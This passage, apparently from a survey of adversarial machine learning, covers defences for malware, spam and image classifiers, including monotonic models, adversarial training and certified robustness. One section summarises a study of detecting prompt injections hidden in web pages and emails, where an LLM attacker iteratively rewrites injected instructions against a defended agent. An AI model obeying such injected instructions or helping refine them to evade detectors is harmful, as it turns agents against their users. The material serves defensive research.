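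Whether an attack transfers depends on how much the hidden features differ from those it was designed against. The blind attacker in the study by Abaid and colleagues did well after guessing features of the right kind, while PDFs made to evade PDFrate almost never evaded Hidost, which uses a different kind of feature. A defender can easily replace one random selection of features with another of the same kind, but the two may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Switching to a different kind would protect him better, but it takes new engineering work, so he would again depend on keeping the design hidden.

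### Scores that can only rise

A defender can avoid secrets altogether by making the attacker's usual edits useless, which for malware means additions. A model g is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the score:

if x ≤ x′ in every position, then g(x) ≤ g(x′).

If φ is also monotonic, meaning that adding content never lowers any feature, no addition can make an object look less malicious. This holds even if the attacker knows every feature and weight and can make unlimited queries.

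The five-word spam filter isn't monotonic, because "meeting" and "invoice" have negative weights. Suppose its owner sets these two weights to zero and changes nothing else. The table compares the original and modified filters on several emails, with word counts in the order free, winner, click, meeting, invoice.

| Email | Counts | Original filter | Monotonic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise email with "w1nner" | (1, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 1.5, spam | 1.5, spam |
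| The same with one "meeting" added | (1, 0, 2, 1, 0) | −0.5, delivered | 1.5, spam |
| The same with ten added | (1, 0, 2, 10, 0) | −18.5, delivered | 1.5, spam |
| Cruise email with "w1nner" and no "click" | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5, delivered | −0.5, delivered |
| "Are you free for the meeting? Click here for the invoice." | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | −2.5, delivered | 0.5, spam |

Adding "meeting" no longer helps the spammer, no matter how many times he adds it. He can still get through by removing or disguising words that count against him, as in the fourth row. Microsoft likewise notes that an attacker can evade monotonic malware models only by removing malicious features.

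The last row shows the drawback of the monotonic filter, which blocks a legitimate email because it can't count "meeting" and "invoice" in the email's favour. Its owner could fix this by subtracting 3 instead of 2, which lowers the score to −0.5. But a spam email containing only "free" and "click" would then also score −0.5, so the filter couldn't block the spam without also blocking the legitimate email.

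Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used more than a million programs to measure how much detection is lost by making a classifier monotonic. They report that their monotonic detector caught 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted classifier.

The features must also be monotonic, meaning that adding content never lowers their values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* notes that common choices such as histograms usually are not. For example, the fraction of a file's bytes that have a certain value falls when an attacker adds other bytes. PDFrate's relative positions have the same problem because they can fall as a file grows. Logs of what a program does while it runs are more suitable. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*,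 each new log line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious, so the detector can raise an alarm before the program finishes, and later activity cannot cancel it.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of the features. The theorem doesn't specify that processing, so the paper proposes ERDALT, a method that learns it together with a monotonic classifier.

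### Reducing the cost in accuracy

A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are zero or more and its activation functions never decrease. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts from a network of this kind that classifies malware from yes-or-no features, then relaxes the restriction on weights to recover some accuracy.

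Relaxing the requirement for non-negative weights in the wrong layers can remove the protection it provides. *More Is Never Less* reports on a network with non-negative weights only in its last layer. Added features could still lower the values that reached this layer, and a white-box attack evaded the network every time. The restriction also cut the network's accuracy by more than half.

The same paper proposes MalSets, an Android malware detector that needs the restriction only at the end. It turns each of an app's features into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the features. If S is the app's set of features and o the set that the attacker adds, the value in position j becomes

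rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S).

Added features can raise these values but never lower them, so the whole detector is monotonic as long as the final layer's weights are non-negative. The earlier layers can use both positive and negative weights. MalSets also takes features as text, so it can use features that didn't exist when it was trained.

The experiment used 224,965 apps from Google Play. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 and received 400 newly labelled apps each month. The table gives their F1 scores over 30 later months. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 100. The last two columns give the average share of previously detected malware that got past each detector in a white-box attack using code from harmless apps.

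| Design | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Evasion, ordinary version | Evasion, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network on Drebin's features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The monotonic decision trees follow the design of Incer and colleagues. The guarantee still lowers MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets does better than the ordinary versions of the three older designs, partly because it can use more features. If a harmless app has every feature that a monotonic detector can find in a piece of malware, the detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. *More Is Never Less* finds that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all of them.

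The zeros follow from the design, so a cleverer way of adding code wouldn't change them. But the monotonic version's advantage was small in another test, where the attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps also entered the monthly retraining. The ordinary version of MalSets had an F1 score of 36.7, compared with 38.4 for the monotonic version. The ordinary version's score fell to 30.3 when the attacker altered apps further to make them less likely to be among the 400 chosen for labelling. The guarantee therefore helps most when the defender can't quickly find and label the altered malware.

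The experiment excludes attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, as Berger and colleagues did by encrypting an app's text.

### Spreading the weight and dropping cheap features

Another approach lets the attacker make progress but forces him to change more features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis et al., 2017) does this with Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that limits how large any weight can be during training.

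Suppose a piece of malware scores 3, and twelve harmless features have negative weights that add up to −5. If two of them have a weight of −2 each and the other ten have −0.1 each, the attacker can bring the score to −1 by adding just the two strong ones. If all twelve have the same weight, −5/12, he needs eight to get below zero. In general, if the largest weight has size m, an attacker who switches features on or off needs at least s/m changes to bring a score of s down to zero.

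This protects the detector only if each change takes the attacker effort. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM by inserting code that could add many harmless features at once. The hardening also reduced detection when there was no attack, with Sec-SVM catching 69% of the malware in their test set and Drebin catching 90%. *More Is Never Less* found a smaller difference on newer apps, with F1 scores of 26.9 for Sec-SVM and 30.5 for Drebin, but the white-box attack again evaded both detectors completely.

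The defender can instead drop the features that are easiest to change, which is the other route to robustness in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. If the attacker can't affect any of the features, the defender can use any classifier. PDFrate has obvious candidates for removal, such as the features describing the author's name.

A feature that is easy to fake can still be useful against attackers who don't bother to fake it. For example, dropping PDFrate's font count would make deliberate evasion harder, but PDFrate would then be more likely to miss malware from careless attackers, which often has no fonts. The most reliable features are those the malicious behaviour requires, but a designer may not know which these are.

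A shorter list of features isn't always safer, either. Smutz and Stavrou argue that PDFrate's overlapping features made it harder to evade, because an attacker who changed one also disturbed others. But the Windows malware detector with a small, hand-picked set of features held up far better than the one with a large standard set. Robustness depends on whether an attacker can easily change each feature without changing others, which can't be judged from the length of the list.

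### What carries over to raw input

The owner of an image classifier can't hide the pixels from the person who submits them. Monotonic models don't suit photographs either. Adding content to a malicious program is much easier than removing it, but an attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it. If a model's score could only rise with brightness, the attacker could still lower it by darkening the picture.

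This defence is more promising for programs read as raw bytes. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tried non-negative weights on MalConv in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The network already keeps only each filter's strongest response, as MalSets does with its features. If the later weights are non-negative, adding new blocks of bytes to the end of a file can't lower the score, as long as this doesn't push anything past the length limit. Inserting bytes in the middle can lower the score, because everything after them moves and MalConv divides the code into different blocks. The responses to the malicious code can then fall, even though the attacker has removed nothing.

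Spreading weight evenly across inputs can make an image classifier easier to fool. A linear model with weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) both have squared weights that add up to 4. An attacker who can change one input by 1, much like someone adding features to malware, can shift the first model's score by 2 but the second's by only 1, so spreading the weight helps against this attacker. But an attacker who can change every input by ε, as is usual in attacks on images, can shift the first model's score by 2ε and the second's by 4ε.

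Owners of image classifiers have also tried to hide the gradient, for example by adding randomness or by processing the picture in a way that has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on the gradient being hidden. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. When a processing step had no useful gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth approximation instead, much as Carlini and Wagner had treated MP3 conversion as if it changed nothing. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, the method that Chen and colleagues later adapted to guess at secret selections of features.

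Hiding the gradient makes it harder to find a picture that fools the network, but such pictures still exist, and an attacker who finds one can submit it. By contrast, if a monotonic detector detects a piece of malware, it also detects every version made only by adding content, so even a better search can't find additions that would hide that malware.

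## Defending by training against altered inputs

A monotonic malware detector withstands any number of additions, but only because its designer built it for that one kind of change. Adversarial training can prepare a model for any change the defender can search for. The defender attacks the model during training, adds the altered objects to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the model, and then repeats the process on the new model.

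Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, call training against altered inputs the main defence that has held up over time. It is usually traced to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues.

### One search inside another

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error J small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even on the most damaging version of each example:

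min over θ of the average of [ max J(θ, φ(z′), y), taken over all z′ in S(z) ].

Here z is a training object, y is its correct label, and S(z) is the set of altered objects that the defender wants the model to withstand. The inner search looks through S(z) for the object with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

For a picture z, S(z) usually contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from z's by more than ε. The standard inner search is PGD, which takes repeated sign steps within that limit. With ten steps, the defender needs eleven gradient calculations per picture, ten for the attack and one to adjust the weights, while ordinary training needs only one.

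For a linear model, the defender can skip the inner search. The worst change within ε lowers a malicious object's score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, so he can subtract that amount from the score during training. For a deep network, he can't normally calculate the worst change and has to hope that his attack comes close to it. If it doesn't, the training error may be low even though the model is still easy to fool.

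### Choosing the changes to train against

A model trained this way learns to withstand the changes in S(z), but it may not learn to withstand others. Suppose the owner of the five-word spam filter trains it against a spammer who can add the word "meeting" once. The cruise email with "w1nner" scores 1.5, and adding one "meeting" lowers the score to −0.5. Training might change the weight of "meeting" from −2 to −1. The filter then gives the attacked email a score of 0.5 and blocks it, but a spammer who adds "meeting" twice lowers the score to −0.5 and still gets through.

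If S(z) allows any number of added words, training eliminates all negative weights, because an attacker could otherwise get any spam delivered by repeating a word with a negative weight enough times. This produces the monotonic filter, with its extra mistakes on legitimate email.

A norm bound would be a poor fit for this filter. If each of the five counts could change by at most 1, the inner attacker could delete the word "free", which the spammer may need for his offer. But it couldn't add "meeting" twice, which has no downside for the spammer. Training against the deletion would reduce the filter's accuracy, and the filter would remain vulnerable to the addition. PDFrate's designers had a similar problem when they trained against random feature values and mimicry still succeeded.

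Norm bounds on pictures exclude crops and other changes that attackers use, but an attacker who controls the pixels can make nearly every change within the bound. For a program, S(z) should contain the versions that an attacker can produce through edits that preserve its behaviour. Searching through these versions is slow because there is usually no gradient to follow from the model back to the edits. Researchers have therefore studied whether training on altered feature vectors, which takes much less computation, also protects against realizable attacks.

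### Training on feature vectors

PAD, the Android defence by Li and colleagues, relies on the argument that a detector which withstands every feature vector within wide enough limits will also withstand real apps. Its inner search for the worst vector combines several gradient attacks, since any one of them might miss it. PAD also trains a second model to recognise vectors that look unlike ordinary apps. If the detector classifies an app as harmless but the second model flags it, PAD returns "not sure".

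On one collection of Android apps, PAD kept an accuracy of at least 83.45% under 27 different attacks. The exception was mimicry by an attacker who could copy ten harmless apps in turn and submit the most successful result. The defense lowered accuracy by less than 2.16% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues also tested PAD on real altered apps, where it did as well as or better than many commercial scanners on VirusTotal but worse than two of them. The attacker knew PAD's features but not the scanners', which put PAD at a disadvantage in this comparison.

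Another way to make vectors more realistic is to fix the conserved features, those that the malicious behaviour requires, during the inner search. If every message from a spammer must link to his booking site, for example, the presence of a link is a conserved feature. If the inner attacker may delete the link, the filter learns not to rely on links. If the defender forbids that change, the filter can put more weight on links and less on words that the spammer can easily replace. Tong and colleagues applied this idea in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019). Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik cite that paper in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) as evidence that suitably constrained feature-space training can protect against realizable attacks.

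Holding features fixed requires the defender to know which ones the attacker needs. Holding too many fixed would make the model rely on features that an attacker can change.

### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that feature-space training worked very badly for a neural network that is part of a widely used antivirus product. The network's input is a report of what a Windows program did in a sandbox, divided into 13 categories such as files written, registry keys read and API calls.

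Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent edits the report of a malicious program until the network classifies the program as harmless. It can add entries to any category and replace names such as file names, but it can't replace API calls or remove anything, because either could break the program. When an entry appears in several places, the agent has to make the same change in each.

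Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining. They then trained a new agent against each finished model and tested the agent on reports that were not in the model's training data. The table gives the agent's success rate with a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report. These limits are high, since an average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Task | Training | Success, 1,000 changes | Success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy without attack |
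|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect malware | ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Detect malware | on gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Detect malware | on permitted edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Name the malware family | ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Name the malware family | on gradient attacks | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Name the malware family | on permitted edits | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

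Training on gradient attacks hardly helped. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that following the gradient often produces vectors that match no valid report, or changes that an attacker would have no reason to make. Training on these leaves the model open to ordinary edits. Training on the permitted edits almost eliminated successful attacks without reducing accuracy.

Retraining also changed what the network relied on. In the model that classifies malware by family, API calls became the most important entries for the decision. They were the only category in which the agent couldn't replace entries, so the network had learned to rely on something close to conserved features without anyone specifying them.

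The defence is near-perfect against an attacker who can make the same edits as the agent used in training. The malware also came from only three families, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose because they act maliciously even without an internet connection. A wider range of malware might have been harder to protect against.

The agent edited the reports rather than the programs. The researchers estimated that running every altered program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They point out that a defender doesn't need working malware for training, only reports that working malware could produce. To check that the edits were possible, they changed the sandbox's monitoring software to apply them while programs ran, and verified a handful of cases by hand.

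They also offer a theorem that if the best possible attacker with a given set of edits succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model is robust to those edits with probability p. This is close to a definition, and it provides a guarantee only if the trained agent is the best possible attacker, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

### Where the cheap method did nearly as well

According to Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) also found that realistic attacks can be much better training material when there is a gap between objects and their features. But the advantage varies, and Liu and colleagues found almost none for text.

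They studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. Their detector examines each sentence of the text and removes those it considers malicious. A fixed language encoder turns the sentence into 2,048 numbers. Half describe the sentence alone, and the other half describe how much it changes the encoding of the user's request and the whole text. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the sentence.

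Liu and colleagues hardened this small network in two ways. Feature-space training altered each vector with one sign-gradient step, which could move each number by up to a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of the vector. The resulting vectors might not correspond to any sentence. In paraphrase training, a language model rewrote each malicious instruction in seven styles, and the encoder processed the results. These paraphrases were real sentences, but they were not optimized to fool the detector.

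The test used a much stronger attacker, a language model that rewrote each instruction over six rounds and received feedback on whether each attempt had worked on the defended agent. The parameter α is the weight that training gives to altered examples, from 0 (no altered examples) to 1 (only altered examples). For two collections of tasks, the table gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

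| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks successful | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| No adversarial training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Feature vectors, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Feature vectors, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
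| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The two methods gave similar results, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness for the same protection. Liu and colleagues conclude that the usual tools of adversarial machine learning may work for text, even though these tools produce vectors that don't correspond to any sentence.

That conclusion is safer for AgentDojo than for AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and tools that the detector had not seen in training. On AgentDyn, feature-space training with α = 0.01 lowered the rate of successful attacks by less than two percentage points and the rate of completed tasks by twelve. With an even smaller α of 0.001, successful attacks rose to 10.7%. The two methods could easily look alike there because neither achieves much. Training reduced successful attacks on banking tasks with almost no loss of usefulness,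 but on GitHub tasks it made the agent much less useful and stopped few extra attacks.

The form of the features probably explains part of the contrast with the antivirus study. A paraphrase can shift many of the 2,048 numbers slightly, roughly as a sign step does. An attacker who edits a sandbox report adds or replaces whole entries, which small steps along the gradient imitate poorly. The limits on each inner attacker also matter, so the two studies don't isolate a single cause.

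### Training against a learned attacker

A defender who uses only real edits still has to choose how to search through them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches that used the same edits to Android apps. The edits were pieces of code from harmless apps, like those Pierazzi and colleagues had inserted into malware. For the features used by Drebin, there were 3,143 pieces to choose from.

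The older search, by Pierazzi and colleagues, works on each app separately and picks the pieces of code that most lower the detector's score. REPLICANT instead learns a general policy by reinforcement learning. At each step, it either adds another piece of code or submits the app to the detector. It loses one point for each added piece and each failed submission, and gains a large reward when the detector accepts the app. It can therefore learn which edits tend to work and when submitting the app is worthwhile.

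McFadden and colleagues first tested REPLICANT as an attack. The attacker trained the policy on a surrogate, saw only the target's labels and could make 20 queries per app. The study covered seven types of detector and three sets of features. When the surrogate had the same design and features as the target but different training data, 96.6% of the apps evaded detection. When only the features differed, 78.8% did. Using the wrong features therefore made the attack less successful, but querying the target made up for much of the loss. When the attacker prepared the apps on the surrogate and did not adapt them to the target's labels, only 42.5% evaded detection.

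Much of REPLICANT's success came from the edits themselves. Across all combinations of surrogate and target, it succeeded with 78.8% of apps, while a program that chose edits and queries at random succeeded with 59.4%.

For adversarial training, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector and its scores. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new policy and added every altered app that evaded the detector while the policy was learning to the detector's training data. They did the same with the older search, then tested both groups of detectors against both attacks. The table gives the average share of malware that got past the detectors using Drebin's features.

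| Detectors trained against | Older search succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Older search | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training against REPLICANT protected the detectors from both REPLICANT and the older search. The older search is greedy and always makes the same choices, so it keeps producing similar altered apps, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. Training against the older search gave less protection against REPLICANT, especially for random forests, which then let through only 7.8% of the older search's apps but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A defender who tested them only with the older search would have thought them safe.

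Some detectors did worse than the averages suggest. One neural-network detector trained against REPLICANT still let through 51.2% of the older search's apps. The training also lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, however, the average score was slightly higher with adversarial training (29.5) than without it (26.7). McFadden and colleagues think the altered apps helped the detectors recognise some later malware.

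Their next experiment tested what happens when S(z) is too small. They trained detectors against a version of REPLICANT limited to half of the available code pieces. A new REPLICANT attacker with the same half succeeded with 8.7% of apps, but one with the complete set succeeded with 91.3%. Detectors trained against the older search did even worse, with attacks succeeding on 96.1% of apps. So the detectors had mostly learned to withstand particular pieces of code, and little of this carried over to new pieces, even though those also came from harmless apps and worked the same way.

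A real attacker can collect new code at any time, so the defender has to keep training. Each month, McFadden and colleagues added 400 newly labelled apps to the training data, along with new altered versions of the malware among them. Over three years, the detectors' F1 score averaged 49.0, compared with 49.8 for monthly updates without altered apps, and attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. But these attackers kept using policies learned before the defence began. Against adversarial training without monthly updates, the same outdated attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time, whereas new attackers had reached 9.9%.

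Like the antivirus study, this one calculated the effects of the edits instead of building every altered app. This is reasonable for pieces of code whose features are already known, but it doesn't account for apps that would fail to build.

### Tests that still alter only the features

Many evaluations still use altered vectors without checking whether an attacker could produce them. In Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, the attacker moves the features of malicious network traffic towards the average of harmless traffic:

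x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

where μ is that average and ε runs from 0 to 1. The attacker can change 23 of the 29 features. Atif and Ali keep packet counts whole and rule out negative values, but they state that this doesn't guarantee that anyone could send the traffic and still carry out the attack.

At ε = 0.2, the F1 score of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 0.997 to 0.619, while that of a small language model that reads the features as text fell only from 0.994 to 0.968. At ε = 0.4, XGBoost's score recovered to 0.820, although a larger ε should make the attack stronger. This suggests that the result depends heavily on which thresholds the vectors happen to cross.

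Atif and Ali call their results an upper bound on robustness because some of the changes may be impossible in practice. But if a real attacker can't make some of the changes, the detector should do at least as well against him, which would make the measured robustness a lower bound. However, they note that a stronger attacker could move each piece of traffic towards a similar harmless one instead of a single average. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how the detectors would do against real traffic.

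Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, are more careful about what their test shows. They attacked models that classify a row of numbers by comparing it with labelled rows supplied at the same time, without further training. Their evasion attack on intrusion detection could change all 75 features in one dataset and all 114 in the other, with no rules to keep the features consistent. It usually did better than random noise of the same size. They describe the result as "model-space vulnerability" and don't claim that every altered row could be real traffic.

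### Guarantees from random noise

Tests of an adversarially trained network can show that particular attacks fail, but a better attack may still succeed. A certified defence includes a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the classifier's decision. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for large networks without analysing their weights.

For a picture, the defender makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell-shaped normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network classifies each copy, and the most common answer becomes the decision. If a share p of the copies, more than half, receives that answer, no change with a straight-line length below

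R = σ · q(p)

can alter the decision. Here q(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest share p of a normal distribution. For p = 0.99, q(p) is about 2.33.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the original picture and one on the altered picture. The clouds have the same shape. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker's change moves the centre straight towards a flat boundary, and all the wrongly classified copies lie beyond it. If 99% of the original cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 2.33σ from the boundary. Any change smaller than that leaves the new centre, and more than half of the new cloud, on the correct side.

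With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99% agreement, R is 1.16. An attacker could change a single pixel value from black to full brightness without altering the decision. If the change were spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the guarantee would cover up to about three quarters of one brightness step per value.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight. But the network has to recognise pictures under heavy noise, since σ = 0.5 is half the full brightness range. With less noise, p may be higher but R tends to shrink. The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the estimate must be cautious, and there is still a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

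This kind of noise doesn't suit a program file, because the byte values are only labels. Counting the positions where two files differ doesn't work well either, because one inserted byte shifts everything after it and may make nearly every position look different. A better measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another.

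The defender can get a certificate for edit distance by deleting bytes at random. He makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with probability d, applies the detector to each shortened copy, and takes a vote over the results. The shortened files don't have to run, because the detector only reads them.

Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. In a share dʳ of the copies, random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is the same as if he had never touched the file. If the detector calls a share p of the original file's copies malicious, it gets at most 1 − p of them wrong. So it must still call at least

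dʳ − (1 − p)

of the altered file's copies malicious. The same bound covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. As long as it is above one half, the vote can't change.

With d = 0.995 and p = 0.99, the bound stays above one half for up to 134 edits, so an attacker can insert, delete or replace that many bytes anywhere in the file and the detector will still classify it as malware. This guarantee requires the detector to recognise the malware from about 0.5% of its bytes, or roughly 5,000 bytes of a million-byte file. If the defender deletes only 90% of the bytes, the guarantee for the same p covers just six edits.

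A limit of 134 bytes would cover an attack that overwrites only unused values in the old 64-byte DOS header, but not the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, who added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of a file. The non-negative version of MalConv resists such padding, but it offers no similar guarantee when an attacker replaces bytes the detector relied on.
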